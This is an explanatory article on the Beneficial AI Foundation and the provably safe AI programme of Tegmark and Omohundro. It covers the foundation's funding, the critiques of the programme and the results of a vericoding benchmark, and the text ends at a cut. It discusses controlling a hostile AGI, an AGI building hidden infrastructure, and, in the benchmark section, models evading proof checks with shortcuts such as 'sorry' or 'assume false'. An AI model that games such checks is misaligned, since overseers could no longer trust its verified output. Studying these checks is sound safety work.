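# The Beneficial AI Foundation and Max Tegmark's programme for provably safe AI

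## The foundation: purpose, people and money

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) is a small American nonprofit that works on software with mathematical proofs of correctness. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). BAIF's researchers build tools and test sets for a method in which a person states exactly what a program must do, an AI writes the program and a proof that it does so, and separate software checks the proof. Tegmark's team was applying this method to the messaging app Signal by November 2025, and BAIF publicly launched Signal Shot, a project for that work, in April 2026.

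BAIF's motive is to control very capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that building such systems to satisfy proved requirements is the only path that guarantees control over them. BAIF's version of the idea appears in an undated job advertisement that a user named Helia posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A neural network learns from data, and nobody can tell from its internals what it will do, so BAIF proposes to leave the network out of the finished product. People would instead run "AI-written verified code implementing machine-learned algorithms and knowledge".

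### Specification, code, proof and checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification, with a machine checking the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to Alan Turing and note that it still covers only a tiny fraction of software, because it takes much more human labour than programming. Programmers normally rely on tests instead, running the program on some inputs and checking the outputs. This can reveal a bug but can almost never show that there are none. The Shellshock security flaw, for example, went undiscovered in the Unix Bash shell for 25 years.

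Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. A list of ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and a tester will try a few dozen of them. A verifier starts from a specification (spec for short), a statement in a formal language of what the program must do, without saying how. For sorting, the spec is that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. In Dafny, one of the three verification systems that BAIF uses most, it looks like this:

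```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first line names the function and gives the types of its input, a sequence of whole numbers *a*, and its output, a sequence *b*. The second line is the "in order" condition, which requires that for any two positions in *b*, the number at the earlier one is no larger than the number at the later one. The third line is the "same items" condition, which requires *a* and *b* to be the same multiset. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count, so if 7 occurs twice in *a* it must occur twice in *b*. Conditions on the output are called postconditions. A spec may also have preconditions, which restrict the input. Sorting needs none, but a function that looks up a name by repeatedly halving a list needs the list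 to be in alphabetical order.

The code can use any sorting method. A simple one takes the items one at a time and inserts each into a new list, just before the first larger item, or at the end if there is none. The proof covers every possible input at once. The new list starts empty, so it starts in order. If it is in order before a step, it is still in order afterwards, because the new item goes after everything no larger than itself and before everything larger. Each step also adds exactly one item from the input and removes none. So when the input runs out, the new list is in order and contains exactly the items in the input.

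The proof checker tests whether the rules of logic allow each step in the formal version of this argument. The check requires no insight into sorting and does not depend on who wrote the proof. An AI system can therefore be used here even if nobody trusts it, because a wrong proof fails the check. The checker can also be short. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said the verification program was just 300 lines of Python.

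The weak point is the spec. Delete the third line of the example, and the following body passes:

```
{ b := []; }
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order, so the remaining condition holds and the checker correctly accepts the proof, even though the program is useless. A smaller mistake in the spec, such as using ordinary sets instead of multisets, would let through a program that silently drops duplicates. Even the full spec doesn't limit running time, so a program that went through the 3,628,800 possible arrangements until it found the right one would count as correct.

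Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of the machine-translated specs in their collection by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. In some cases the AI translator had lost part of the content, and in others the human who wrote the original spec had left out part of what the plain-English description asked for.

The three systems differ mainly in who finds the proof. Dafny is a programming language with a largely automatic prover. The programmer writes the code and the conditions, adds hints where necessary, and the system looks for the rest. Verus works in a similar way for programs in Rust, a language that engineers use for fast, low-level code. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, in which a person or an AI builds the proof step by step with commands called tactics. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) stresses that the system's kernel, the part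 that has to be trusted, is small, and that users can export a proof and have another program check it independently. Dafny and Verus hand their logical conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a formula or establishes that none exists. This saves a great deal of work, but users then have to trust the solver too.

BAIF's current division of labour follows from this. Tegmark and his colleagues presented it at a meeting in Paris in April 2026 (Tegmark 2026, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*). Humans write the specs, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks that the proofs are correct. Humans then review the proofs for readability, ease of maintenance and performance. Humans therefore remain responsible for writing the specs, the step that the empty-list program exploits.

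### Income, spending and grants

BAIF's registered address is in Wilmington, Delaware. Its first tax return covers 2022 and reached the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in October 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, a profile built from tax returns. PlainCharity's *Beneficial AI Foundation*, which draws on the IRS's master file of exempt organisations, dates the foundation's tax-exempt ruling to March 2023. The figures for the two later years come from Grantable, a database for people seeking grants, and PlainCharity's rounded numbers for 2024 agree with them.

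| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 | $821 | $0 |
| 2023 | $1,865,000 | $644,009 | $1,230,297 |
| 2024 | $125,000 | $670,550 | $720,808 |

Nearly all the money on record arrived in a single year. In 2024 BAIF spent over five times what it took in, and the money left at the end of that year would have lasted about 13 months at the same rate of spending. Since then it must have raised more, spent less, or had others pay part of its costs. The returns so far do not show which. Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark*, which lists the nonprofits where someone of that name holds office, has three returns for BAIF, the latest for 2024.

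These profiles don't name any donors either. Grantable labels the 2024 return a Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations, but leaves that form's entries for "qualifying distributions" and "net investment income" blank. A private foundation must publicly name its large donors, while an ordinary public charity may withhold their names. If the label is right, the names of BAIF's 2023 backers are on the public record. Otherwise, BAIF has no duty to disclose them.

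BAIF has also given money away. Grantable counts two grants in 2024, worth about $360,000 together, which is more than half of that year's expenses. Impala, another database of funders, names two recipients over the years on record: the University of California, Berkeley, with $440,300, and the Good Ventures Foundation, with $314,200. That comes to $754,500, so some $394,000 must have gone out before 2024. Since BAIF spent only $821 in 2022, the year was 2023. (Grantable has no grants for 2023, and the two databases do not agree on this point.)

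The payment to Good Ventures is odd. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and one of the largest sources of money for AI safety work. Small research nonprofits apply to it for grants; they do not normally make grants to it. The obvious guess is that BAIF was handing back a grant it had not used, which would also make Good Ventures one of its early donors. But Impala gives no purpose for the payment, and it remains unexplained in the public summaries. If it was a refund, then BAIF's real grantmaking so far consists of the money for Berkeley, and Impala's description of BAIF as an organisation focused on grantmaking is misleading. (Impala labels that description as AI-generated.)

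By Impala's figures, the foundation had about $250,000 for everything other than grants in 2023 and about $310,000 in 2024. That is very little for an organisation that publishes research and maintains software.

### Who works there

Tegmark draws no salary from BAIF. The 2024 return lists him as president and treasurer at two hours a week, so others do the daily work. He is also an officer of several other nonprofits, and he gave MIT as his affiliation in both the 2023 paper with Omohundro and the 2025 benchmark paper.

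The best-documented of them is Shaowei Lin. Lim (2026), a formal methods researcher, lists Lin as a referee on an April 2026 CV, with the title Chief Scientist of BAIF. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Lin (2024) presented a report on AI tools for formal verification, written with the nonprofit Atlas Computing. Lin argued that AI could bring verification into wide use within years instead of decades, and that this would strongly favour defenders in computer security.

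The rest of the team can be identified mainly from paper bylines and meeting talks. The benchmark paper lists 13 authors, eight of them affiliated with BAIF: Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg, Lin, Lacramioara Astefanoaei, Jure Kukovec, Alok Singh, Oliver Butterley and Quinn Dougherty. The other five were at MIT. At the Paris meeting, Christiano Braga spoke on verifying protocols, the rules by which two devices exchange messages, and Kukovec spoke on verifying individual functions. Astefanoaei and Alessandro D'Angelo presented parts of VeriLib, BAIF's toolkit for planning and displaying verification projects; D'Angelo's part covered instructions that help AI agents write specs and proofs. Lin closed with the next steps. The slides give no job titles, but they list 16 outside collaborators separately, from universities such as Stanford, Aarhus and the National University of Singapore and from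 companies including Microsoft and Google, so the speakers were presumably BAIF's own people.

A researcher who lists an affiliation on a paper may not work there full-time. For example, Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, introduces Ehrenborg as an AI safety researcher at both BAIF and PIBBSS, another AI safety research organisation.

BAIF's job advertisement offered $70,000 to $180,000 a year, depending on experience, for an "AI Safety Research Scientist" to work with Tegmark, either remotely or near MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Candidates needed significant experience in formal verification and ideally a doctorate. They were also expected to want powerful AI to stay under human control and to worry that current safety methods may not be adequate for it. The roughly $310,000 that BAIF spent in 2024 on things other than grants would have covered four researchers at the bottom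 of that salary range, or fewer than two at the top. BAIF had eight affiliated authors in September 2025, which suggests either that it grew a good deal in the months after its last public return or that several of the eight were part-time or paid by someone else.

Press coverage adds a second founder. When BAIF launched its Signal project, Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) described the foundation as co-founded by Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a Tufts University researcher who studies how people interact with robots. This is plausible, since she is married to Tegmark and they founded the Future of Life Institute together, but it has little support. Neither Grantable nor Cause IQ lists her among BAIF's officers, and her biography, Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, doesn't mention BAIF. These omissions don't contradict the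 press account, because a founder need not hold office.

The couple also run a separate nonprofit, the Social AI Research Institute, with Chita-Tegmark as president and Tegmark as secretary and treasurer. According to Civic Intelligence, it has never had any revenue, and its 2022 expenses were $821, the same as BAIF's. Tegmark lent the institute money for its start-up costs. Presumably $821 was the cost of setting up each nonprofit, and BAIF did nothing else that year.

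### The Future of Life Institute and Beneficial AI Research

The earlier organisation is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Tegmark signed FLI's *Annual Report 2024* as president, and Chita-Tegmark is secretary of its board. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* puts FLI's 2024 revenue at $21.3 million and its expenses at $17.4 million, about 26 times BAIF's.

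On the available evidence, BAIF is linked to the larger Future of Life Institute (FLI) through people rather than funding. The two have the same president, but there is no documented case of FLI giving money to BAIF. FLI's *2023 Grants* describes 16 grants from the year in which BAIF received almost all its known income, and BAIF is not among the recipients. FLI presents that page as a selection, however, so it may omit a grant to BAIF.

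Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author in 2023, belongs to the same circle, and FLI gave him one of its Future of Life Awards in 2024 for his early work on the risks of AI systems. Their joint paper lists his affiliation as Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, California, which is separate from BAIF despite the similar name. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes it as a startup, with Omohundro as founder and chief executive.

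## The 2023 argument for provable safety and the objections to it

BAIF's tools serve one part of a much larger plan, which Tegmark and Omohundro set out in September 2023 in a paper they called a manifesto. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most intellectual tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro assumed that the AGI might be hostile or that hostile people might control it, and they wanted safety that would hold even then. AI companies mostly try to train good behaviour into their models, which Tegmark and Omohundro thought valuable but inadequate. If training makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, an attacker can still find ways to trigger it, and anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public.

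### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a checkable proof that running it satisfies a specification. Provably compliant hardware is the physical counterpart, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or a chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it permits an action. It extends blockchain "smart contracts" from payments to drones, robots and laboratory machines. Provable meta-contracts control who may create or change the other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

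The path has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI rewrites them as proof-carrying code.
3. A global industry standard requires hardware and operating systems that run only code which proves its own compliance, with stricter specs where the risk is greater.

The last step does the enforcing. Code without a valid proof does not run, whoever wrote it and whatever they intended.

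Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated this with a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In it, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, releases it with drones and spreads its message with automated accounts. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan puts a check at every stage. The right-hand column below lists what each check would have to establish.

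| Stage | Check | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Factories sell no chip without provable safety checks | The chip enforces its rules |
| Running the AI | Data-centre chips run only certified programs | The program's proof is valid |
| Designing the virus | The design AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | What the design would do in a human body |
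| Making the DNA | The synthesis machine needs a proof of safety | What the sequence could do |
| Releasing the virus | Drones need a proof of safety to fly | What the flight would lead to |
| Spreading the message | Accounts need proof of humanness | A person is behind the account |

These checks differ greatly in difficulty. A short program can determine whether a proof is valid, since that is a question of logic, but often nobody knows what an unfamiliar molecule would do in a human body.

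Tegmark and Omohundro did not number their premises, but the argument needs five:

1. No intelligence can do what is provably impossible, and proofs are cheap to check.
2. AI will soon make proofs cheap to find.
3. People can specify the harms that matter and model the physical world well enough to prove things about them.
4. Useful abilities can move out of neural networks into ordinary code.
5. Engineers can build compliant hardware, and governments can require it everywhere.

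### Checking proofs and finding them

The premise about impossibility is true, and much of the plan's appeal comes from it. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is also fast. In Metamath, one of the standard proof systems, the time it takes grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) relied on this in a 2026 funding call for AI-assisted formal verification, where it wrote that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

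A proof covers only what its axioms describe. Suppose a proof that a program never reveals a password treats the computer's memory as ideal storage, which changes only when the program writes to it. The proof would not rule out an attacker reading the password from fluctuations in the chip's power supply, because its axioms leave out the power supply. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a worse case, in which a chip has a hidden capacitor that charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a backdoor, even if the software is flawless. Tegmark said in a December 2023 talk that harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics", which requires axioms that are true of the physical machine.

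Tegmark and Omohundro treated finding proofs as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length *n*, there are 2²ⁿ of length 2*n*. Splitting the longer proof into two separate lemmas of length *n* reduces the search to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. With *n* = 20, that is about 2 million instead of 1.1 trillion. Good programmers already divide their work this way, with an informal argument for why each piece is correct, and the proposal relied on language models learning to do the same.

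This premise has held up best. In 2023 the standard example of a verified operating system was the seL4 microkernel, which took human experts an enormous effort. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a single formal-methods specialist reports verifying a whole stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, using AI on ordinary consumer subscriptions. The specialist does not claim that other researchers could expect the same result.

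Even if proofs become easy to produce, people still have to decide what is worth proving. One team funded through ARIA's call is working on Keystone, a project to verify the software that runs large language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes the aim as proving that a fast, heavily optimised program computes exactly the function it should. That would rule out a large class of bugs, but if the model gives dangerous advice, the verified program will still output it.

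### Specifying harm and modelling the world

The idea of proving properties of AI systems is older than the 2023 paper. Seshia and colleagues' *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set the goal of AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness, and described five challenges in reaching it. Verification needs a mathematical statement of the property to prove and a model of the system, which has to include people if the property is that nobody gets hurt.

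Tegmark and Omohundro knew this was hard and suggested starting with easier problems. For example, a formal spec for "nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials" is fairly easy to write. They also listed the blockchain, critical infrastructure and end-to-end encrypted messaging, a field BAIF later entered with Signal. But their bioterrorism example goes beyond such targets, and critics attacked that part of the argument.

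The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, and the world is not one. NASA's engineers used a formal tool on the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the total risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

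Dickson argued that biology is even harder to model, because proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same detail would take roughly a million times that. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would soon supply such models or data.

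Omohundro answered at length in the comments under the essay. His most important reply was that a DNA synthesiser need not determine whether a sequence is harmful. It can refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has judged it safe. The proof then concerns cryptography and the machine's resistance to tampering, which are far easier to specify than harm to a human body.

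This is a good answer to Dickson's simulation argument, but it weakens the guarantee. In the original example, designs were to be "provably safe for humans". Now the proof shows only that the machine made nothing without a committee's approval, and the committee can be wrong. Another commenter thought Dickson had been somewhat reasonable about the more extreme claims but uncharitable, because the proposals included narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

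Omohundro also disputed that a proof about a physical system needs a full simulation. His example was a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. The weight's displacement *x* from its resting point obeys *m x″* = −*k x*. The total energy is *E* = ½*m v*² + ½*k x*², where *v* is the velocity. Its rate of change is *v*(*m x″* + *k x*), which is zero by the equation of motion, so *E* never changes. The kinetic term ½*m v*² cannot be negative, so ½*k x*² can never exceed *E*, and the weight always stays within √(2*E*/*k*) of its resting point. This short proof covers all future time without simulating the motion.

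A commenter replied that nobody should expect such neat laws for a brain-sized neural network. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail. He proposed leaving the prediction to the AI by having infrastructure refuse any request that does not come with a proof that it obeys the rules.

That works only if the rules capture the harm. One commenter asked how anyone would specify that a program never damages another computer on the internet. Every message the program sends might look harmless and still trigger an unknown bug in a database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach, including its bugs. It is much easier to prove that software resists attack than to prove that it poses no threat to anything else.

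The same difficulty arose in a discussion of bridges. Omohundro said that engineers already build millions of reliable bridges from explicit design rules, and that a system such as Lean could certify that a design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and look for whatever the rules fail to cover. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this was the reason to develop stronger methods. I found no reply in which he explains where the stronger rules would come from.

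He did describe how to test a design against them by defining a class of adversaries, then examining everything those adversaries could do and using proofs to rule out the safe regions until nothing dangerous is left. This method can find only the dangers included in the model.

When another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship would never lose power and hit a bridge, Omohundro replied that physical failures are generally unavoidable, but that proof can accurately bound their probability and limit the damage. This position is more defensible than the manifesto's and closer to ordinary safety engineering.

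Writing the rules down correctly is a separate problem. Omohundro expected AI to translate whole engineering handbooks into formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that machine translations from plain language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong, so a valid proof can give false assurance. The review also describes an experiment with AI agents that carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. Provable contracts also check actions one at a time, so they could have the same problem.

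### From proof to quantified assurance

Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Dalrymple and colleagues, and it makes a weaker claim than the 2023 argument. It combines a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which gives an assurance that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The assurance can be a number. For DNA synthesis, in a passage Dickson quotes, the aim is to keep the risk of harmful use "below a conservatively specified bound". The framework also grades each component, so a system with a rough model and a statistical bound counts as a weaker version of the same approach.

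Dickson thought the retreat did not go far enough, arguing that an estimate that a synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is of little use, and that a bound is only as good as the world model behind it. The second point seems logically right to me, because if the model omits a route to harm, the calculated risk omits it too.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* nevertheless seeks "quantitative guarantees" of correctness and fail-safety, including for cyber-physical control systems.

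### Moving ability out of neural networks

The plan also requires that conventional software can reproduce what makes a neural network useful. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Small changes to their internal numbers produce small changes in the output, so a training program can improve them step by step, which is impossible with ordinary code. They argued that this advantage no longer matters after training, when conventional software could run the learned algorithm just as fast.

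They saw two ways to extract the algorithm. An AI can write what it has learned as code, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion. Or a second AI can examine the first one's internals and reconstruct the algorithm. This second way is an ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They admitted that the first way might work only once AGI exists, which some researchers would consider too late.

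Tegmark and Ziming Liu demonstrated the second on a small scale. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the learned algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Unlike addition, translating a novel or recognising a face has no short known algorithm or perfect specification, so even if a tool could extract the code for such a task, it would still be unclear what to prove about it.

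In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He said that cats can't code at all, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into programs. If the trend continues, superintelligence would be easier to control in this respect than present AI. But two species are weak evidence for a trend, and the amount of knowledge that can't be exported could grow even as the exportable share rises. For example, if a system can export 10 of its 100 units of knowledge and its successor can export 500 of 1,000, the share rises from 10% to 50%, but the knowledge left in the network grows from 90 units to 500. That remaining knowledge would still give companies a strong reason to deploy the network.

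### Building the hardware and requiring it everywhere

Secure chips already exist. Apple's devices contain a "secure enclave" for cryptographic keys, and some hardware erases its keys when it detects tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to go much further, with chips that work only in permitted places, or that stop unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens. Their paper lists the theory of provably compliant hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the open problems.

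*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* shows that AI can now help verify a chip's design, but a factory still has to make the chip. Dickson asked how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or added circuits. Checking this would involve intensive, continuing inspection, which loses much of the convenience of a proof that anyone can check. Omohundro proposed provable records of each component's manufacture and maintenance. Those records depend on sensors and factories that are themselves secure, so there would have to be some other way to establish that the first factory is trustworthy.

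Worldwide adoption looks even harder. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a capable open model could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. New standards don't change the machines that people already own. A commenter added that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, an issue Omohundro called "potentially huge". His designs for a stable end state require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. He also expected governments to act only after large AI-powered attacks had begun.

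### Whether it is the only path

If all five premises hold, the plan might work, but it doesn't follow that it is the only one that could. Tegmark and Omohundro based their claim that nothing else could work on Gödel's completeness theorem. Let *A* be a set of axioms that describes a system, and *S* the statement that the system is safe. By the theorem, if *S* is true in every model of *A*, meaning every mathematical structure that fits the axioms, then *S* has a proof from *A*. So if *S* has no proof from *A*, it is false in at least one structure that fits the axioms. They concluded that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

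But the unsafe structure need not be the real system. If the axioms describe a door's lock but leave out its hinges, nobody can prove that the door will hold, even if the hinges are excellent. The inference does work for a fully described computer with finitely many states, since one could in principle list every state it can reach. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, and a flaw may also exist that nobody can find. The theorem gives no reason to think that the attacker will find a flaw when the defender can't find a proof.

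The remaining claim, that only proof can provide a guarantee, is close to a definition if a guarantee means a proof. The 2023 paper moves between this claim and a much stronger one, that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. Omohundro later ranked several other worlds as safer: one without AI, one with a long pause, and one where only a few regulated government laboratories had powerful AI. He considered them out of reach, which is a political judgement on which Gödel's theorem has no bearing.

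Others in the field give proof a smaller role. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, AI-written code should make the method practical at scale, and verification can secure a substantial share of vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a proof that extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Omohundro answered an older objection of this kind, based on the halting problem, by arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs because they can design their own to be verifiable.

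### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark and Omohundro compared their policy to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A drug company must show that its product meets safety standards before selling it, and an AI company would have to do the same before deployment. Society would set the standards, and the hardware would enforce them automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped the policy would also push companies to invest heavily in safety research, as drug approval led to investment in clinical trials.

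Three months later Tegmark made a milder demand. He said AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", just as it is illegal to sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects. Drug trials measure these rates by experiment rather than mathematical proof, so a government could require quantitative bounds even if it rejected most of the 2023 argument. But a trial predicts side effects only if future patients resemble the people in it. As Omohundro pointed out about software testing, an attacker deliberately looks for unusual cases that the tests missed.

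Approval can also slow repairs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* cites FDA rules on software updates as one reason medical device makers are slow to fix security holes. Automatic proof checking would help, because a patch that still meets the old spec could run as soon as its proof passed. A flaw in the spec itself would take longer to fix, since people would first have to agree on a new spec.

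## Experiments on AI-written verified code

The 2023 plan depends on AI that can write programs together with their proofs. BAIF and MIT call this vericoding when the AI works from a formal spec. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which an AI writes code from a plain-English description without any proofs. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues released a benchmark of 12,504 vericoding specs, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The largest earlier vericoding set in their survey had 189 tasks.

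### Sources, translation and screening

Some tasks came from existing verification test sets, such as DafnyBench and Verina. The team replaced their code, helper lemmas and proofs with placeholders. Others came from ordinary programming tests such as APPS and HumanEval, or from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Where a source had only a plain-English description, a language model wrote the formal spec. The team also wrote BigNum, a set of 62 tasks on the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography.

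A language model then translated specs between the three languages. The verifier checked each translation, and the model retried using any errors reported. Another model call compared the result with the original to catch translations that had made the task trivial, for example by replacing a postcondition with "true". After compiling, formatting and quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained. Many are near-duplicates, including 42% of the Dafny tasks taken from DafnyBench and almost all the BigNum tasks, which the team made by splitting up a few larger ones.

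### The test loop

One of the BigNum tasks is to add two binary strings. The spec defines a valid string as a list of 0s and 1s. An empty list has the value 0, and a list with first digit *x* has the value *x* plus twice the value of the rest. The least significant digit therefore comes first, so 0, 1, 1 stands for 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. For any two valid inputs, the spec requires the output to be a valid string whose value is the sum of theirs, but it doesn't mention carrying.

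The test runs as follows:

1. The model receives the spec in a file with holes for the code, the proof and any helper lemmas, and returns text for each hole.
2. A script looks for known ways to cheat, such as Lean's "sorry" or Dafny's "assume false", which make the system accept a claim without proof. The model cannot alter the spec.
3. The verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts in all, or ten on BigNum.

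The code for this task can use the schoolbook method, adding digit by digit and carrying. The proof is harder, because it needs a statement that remains true after every digit. Suppose the program has processed *i* digits. Let *R* be the value of what it has written, *c* the carry, and *A* and *B* the values of the digits still to come. Then

*R* + 2ⁱ(*c* + *A* + *B*) = the sum of the two inputs.

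This holds at the start, when *R*, *c* and *i* are all 0. At the next step the program reads digits *a* and *b*, so *A* = *a* + 2*A′* and *B* = *b* + 2*B′*. It writes *s* and carries *c′*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*. Substituting gives

*R* + 2ⁱ(*c* + *A* + *B*) = (*R* + 2ⁱ*s*) + 2ⁱ⁺¹(*c′* + *A′* + *B′*),

which is the same statement for *i* + 1 digits. When the digits run out, *A* and *B* are 0, the program writes the last carry, and the output has the right value.

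In Dafny and Verus, the function that computes a string's value is "ghost" code, which exists only for the proof, so the program cannot call it. The Lean version has no such restriction, so a program could convert both strings to integers, add them and convert the result back.

### Results

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models without any special training. The headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. The best single models did considerably worse.

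| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
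| At least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS, which have weaker specifications. At least one model succeeded on each of 41.8% of those tasks, and including them would raise Lean's combined figure to about 36%.

Success also varied a great deal by source. These figures again count tasks that at least one model solved:

| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
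|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Verina | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy, triple format | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumPy, simple format | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny leads on every source, but much of the gap between Verus and Lean comes from one source. A quarter of the Lean tasks are NumPy specs in a "triple" format that relies on a new Lean feature, which the models had probably seldom seen. Without that source, the rates are about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by using matched tasks on classical algorithms in all three systems.

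Unfamiliar syntax can also make a model look worse at proof than it is. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post by an outside contributor, describes translating 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK, a verifiable form of the Ada language. A small model solved none of them in five attempts, and failed every time by not initialising an array. With a short written explanation of the idiom it solved 19 at the first attempt. (Some of the tasks closely resembled ones that the explanation drew on.)

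Bursuc and colleagues also used the Verina tasks to test whether adding a plain-English description helps. It made no statistically significant difference, though scores were slightly lower on average with the description. In Dafny, the share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6%. This is plausible for small tasks with complete specs, where a description adds little. The test didn't measure whether an AI can turn a description into a good spec, because the benchmark always supplies the spec.

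### Weak specs and small programs

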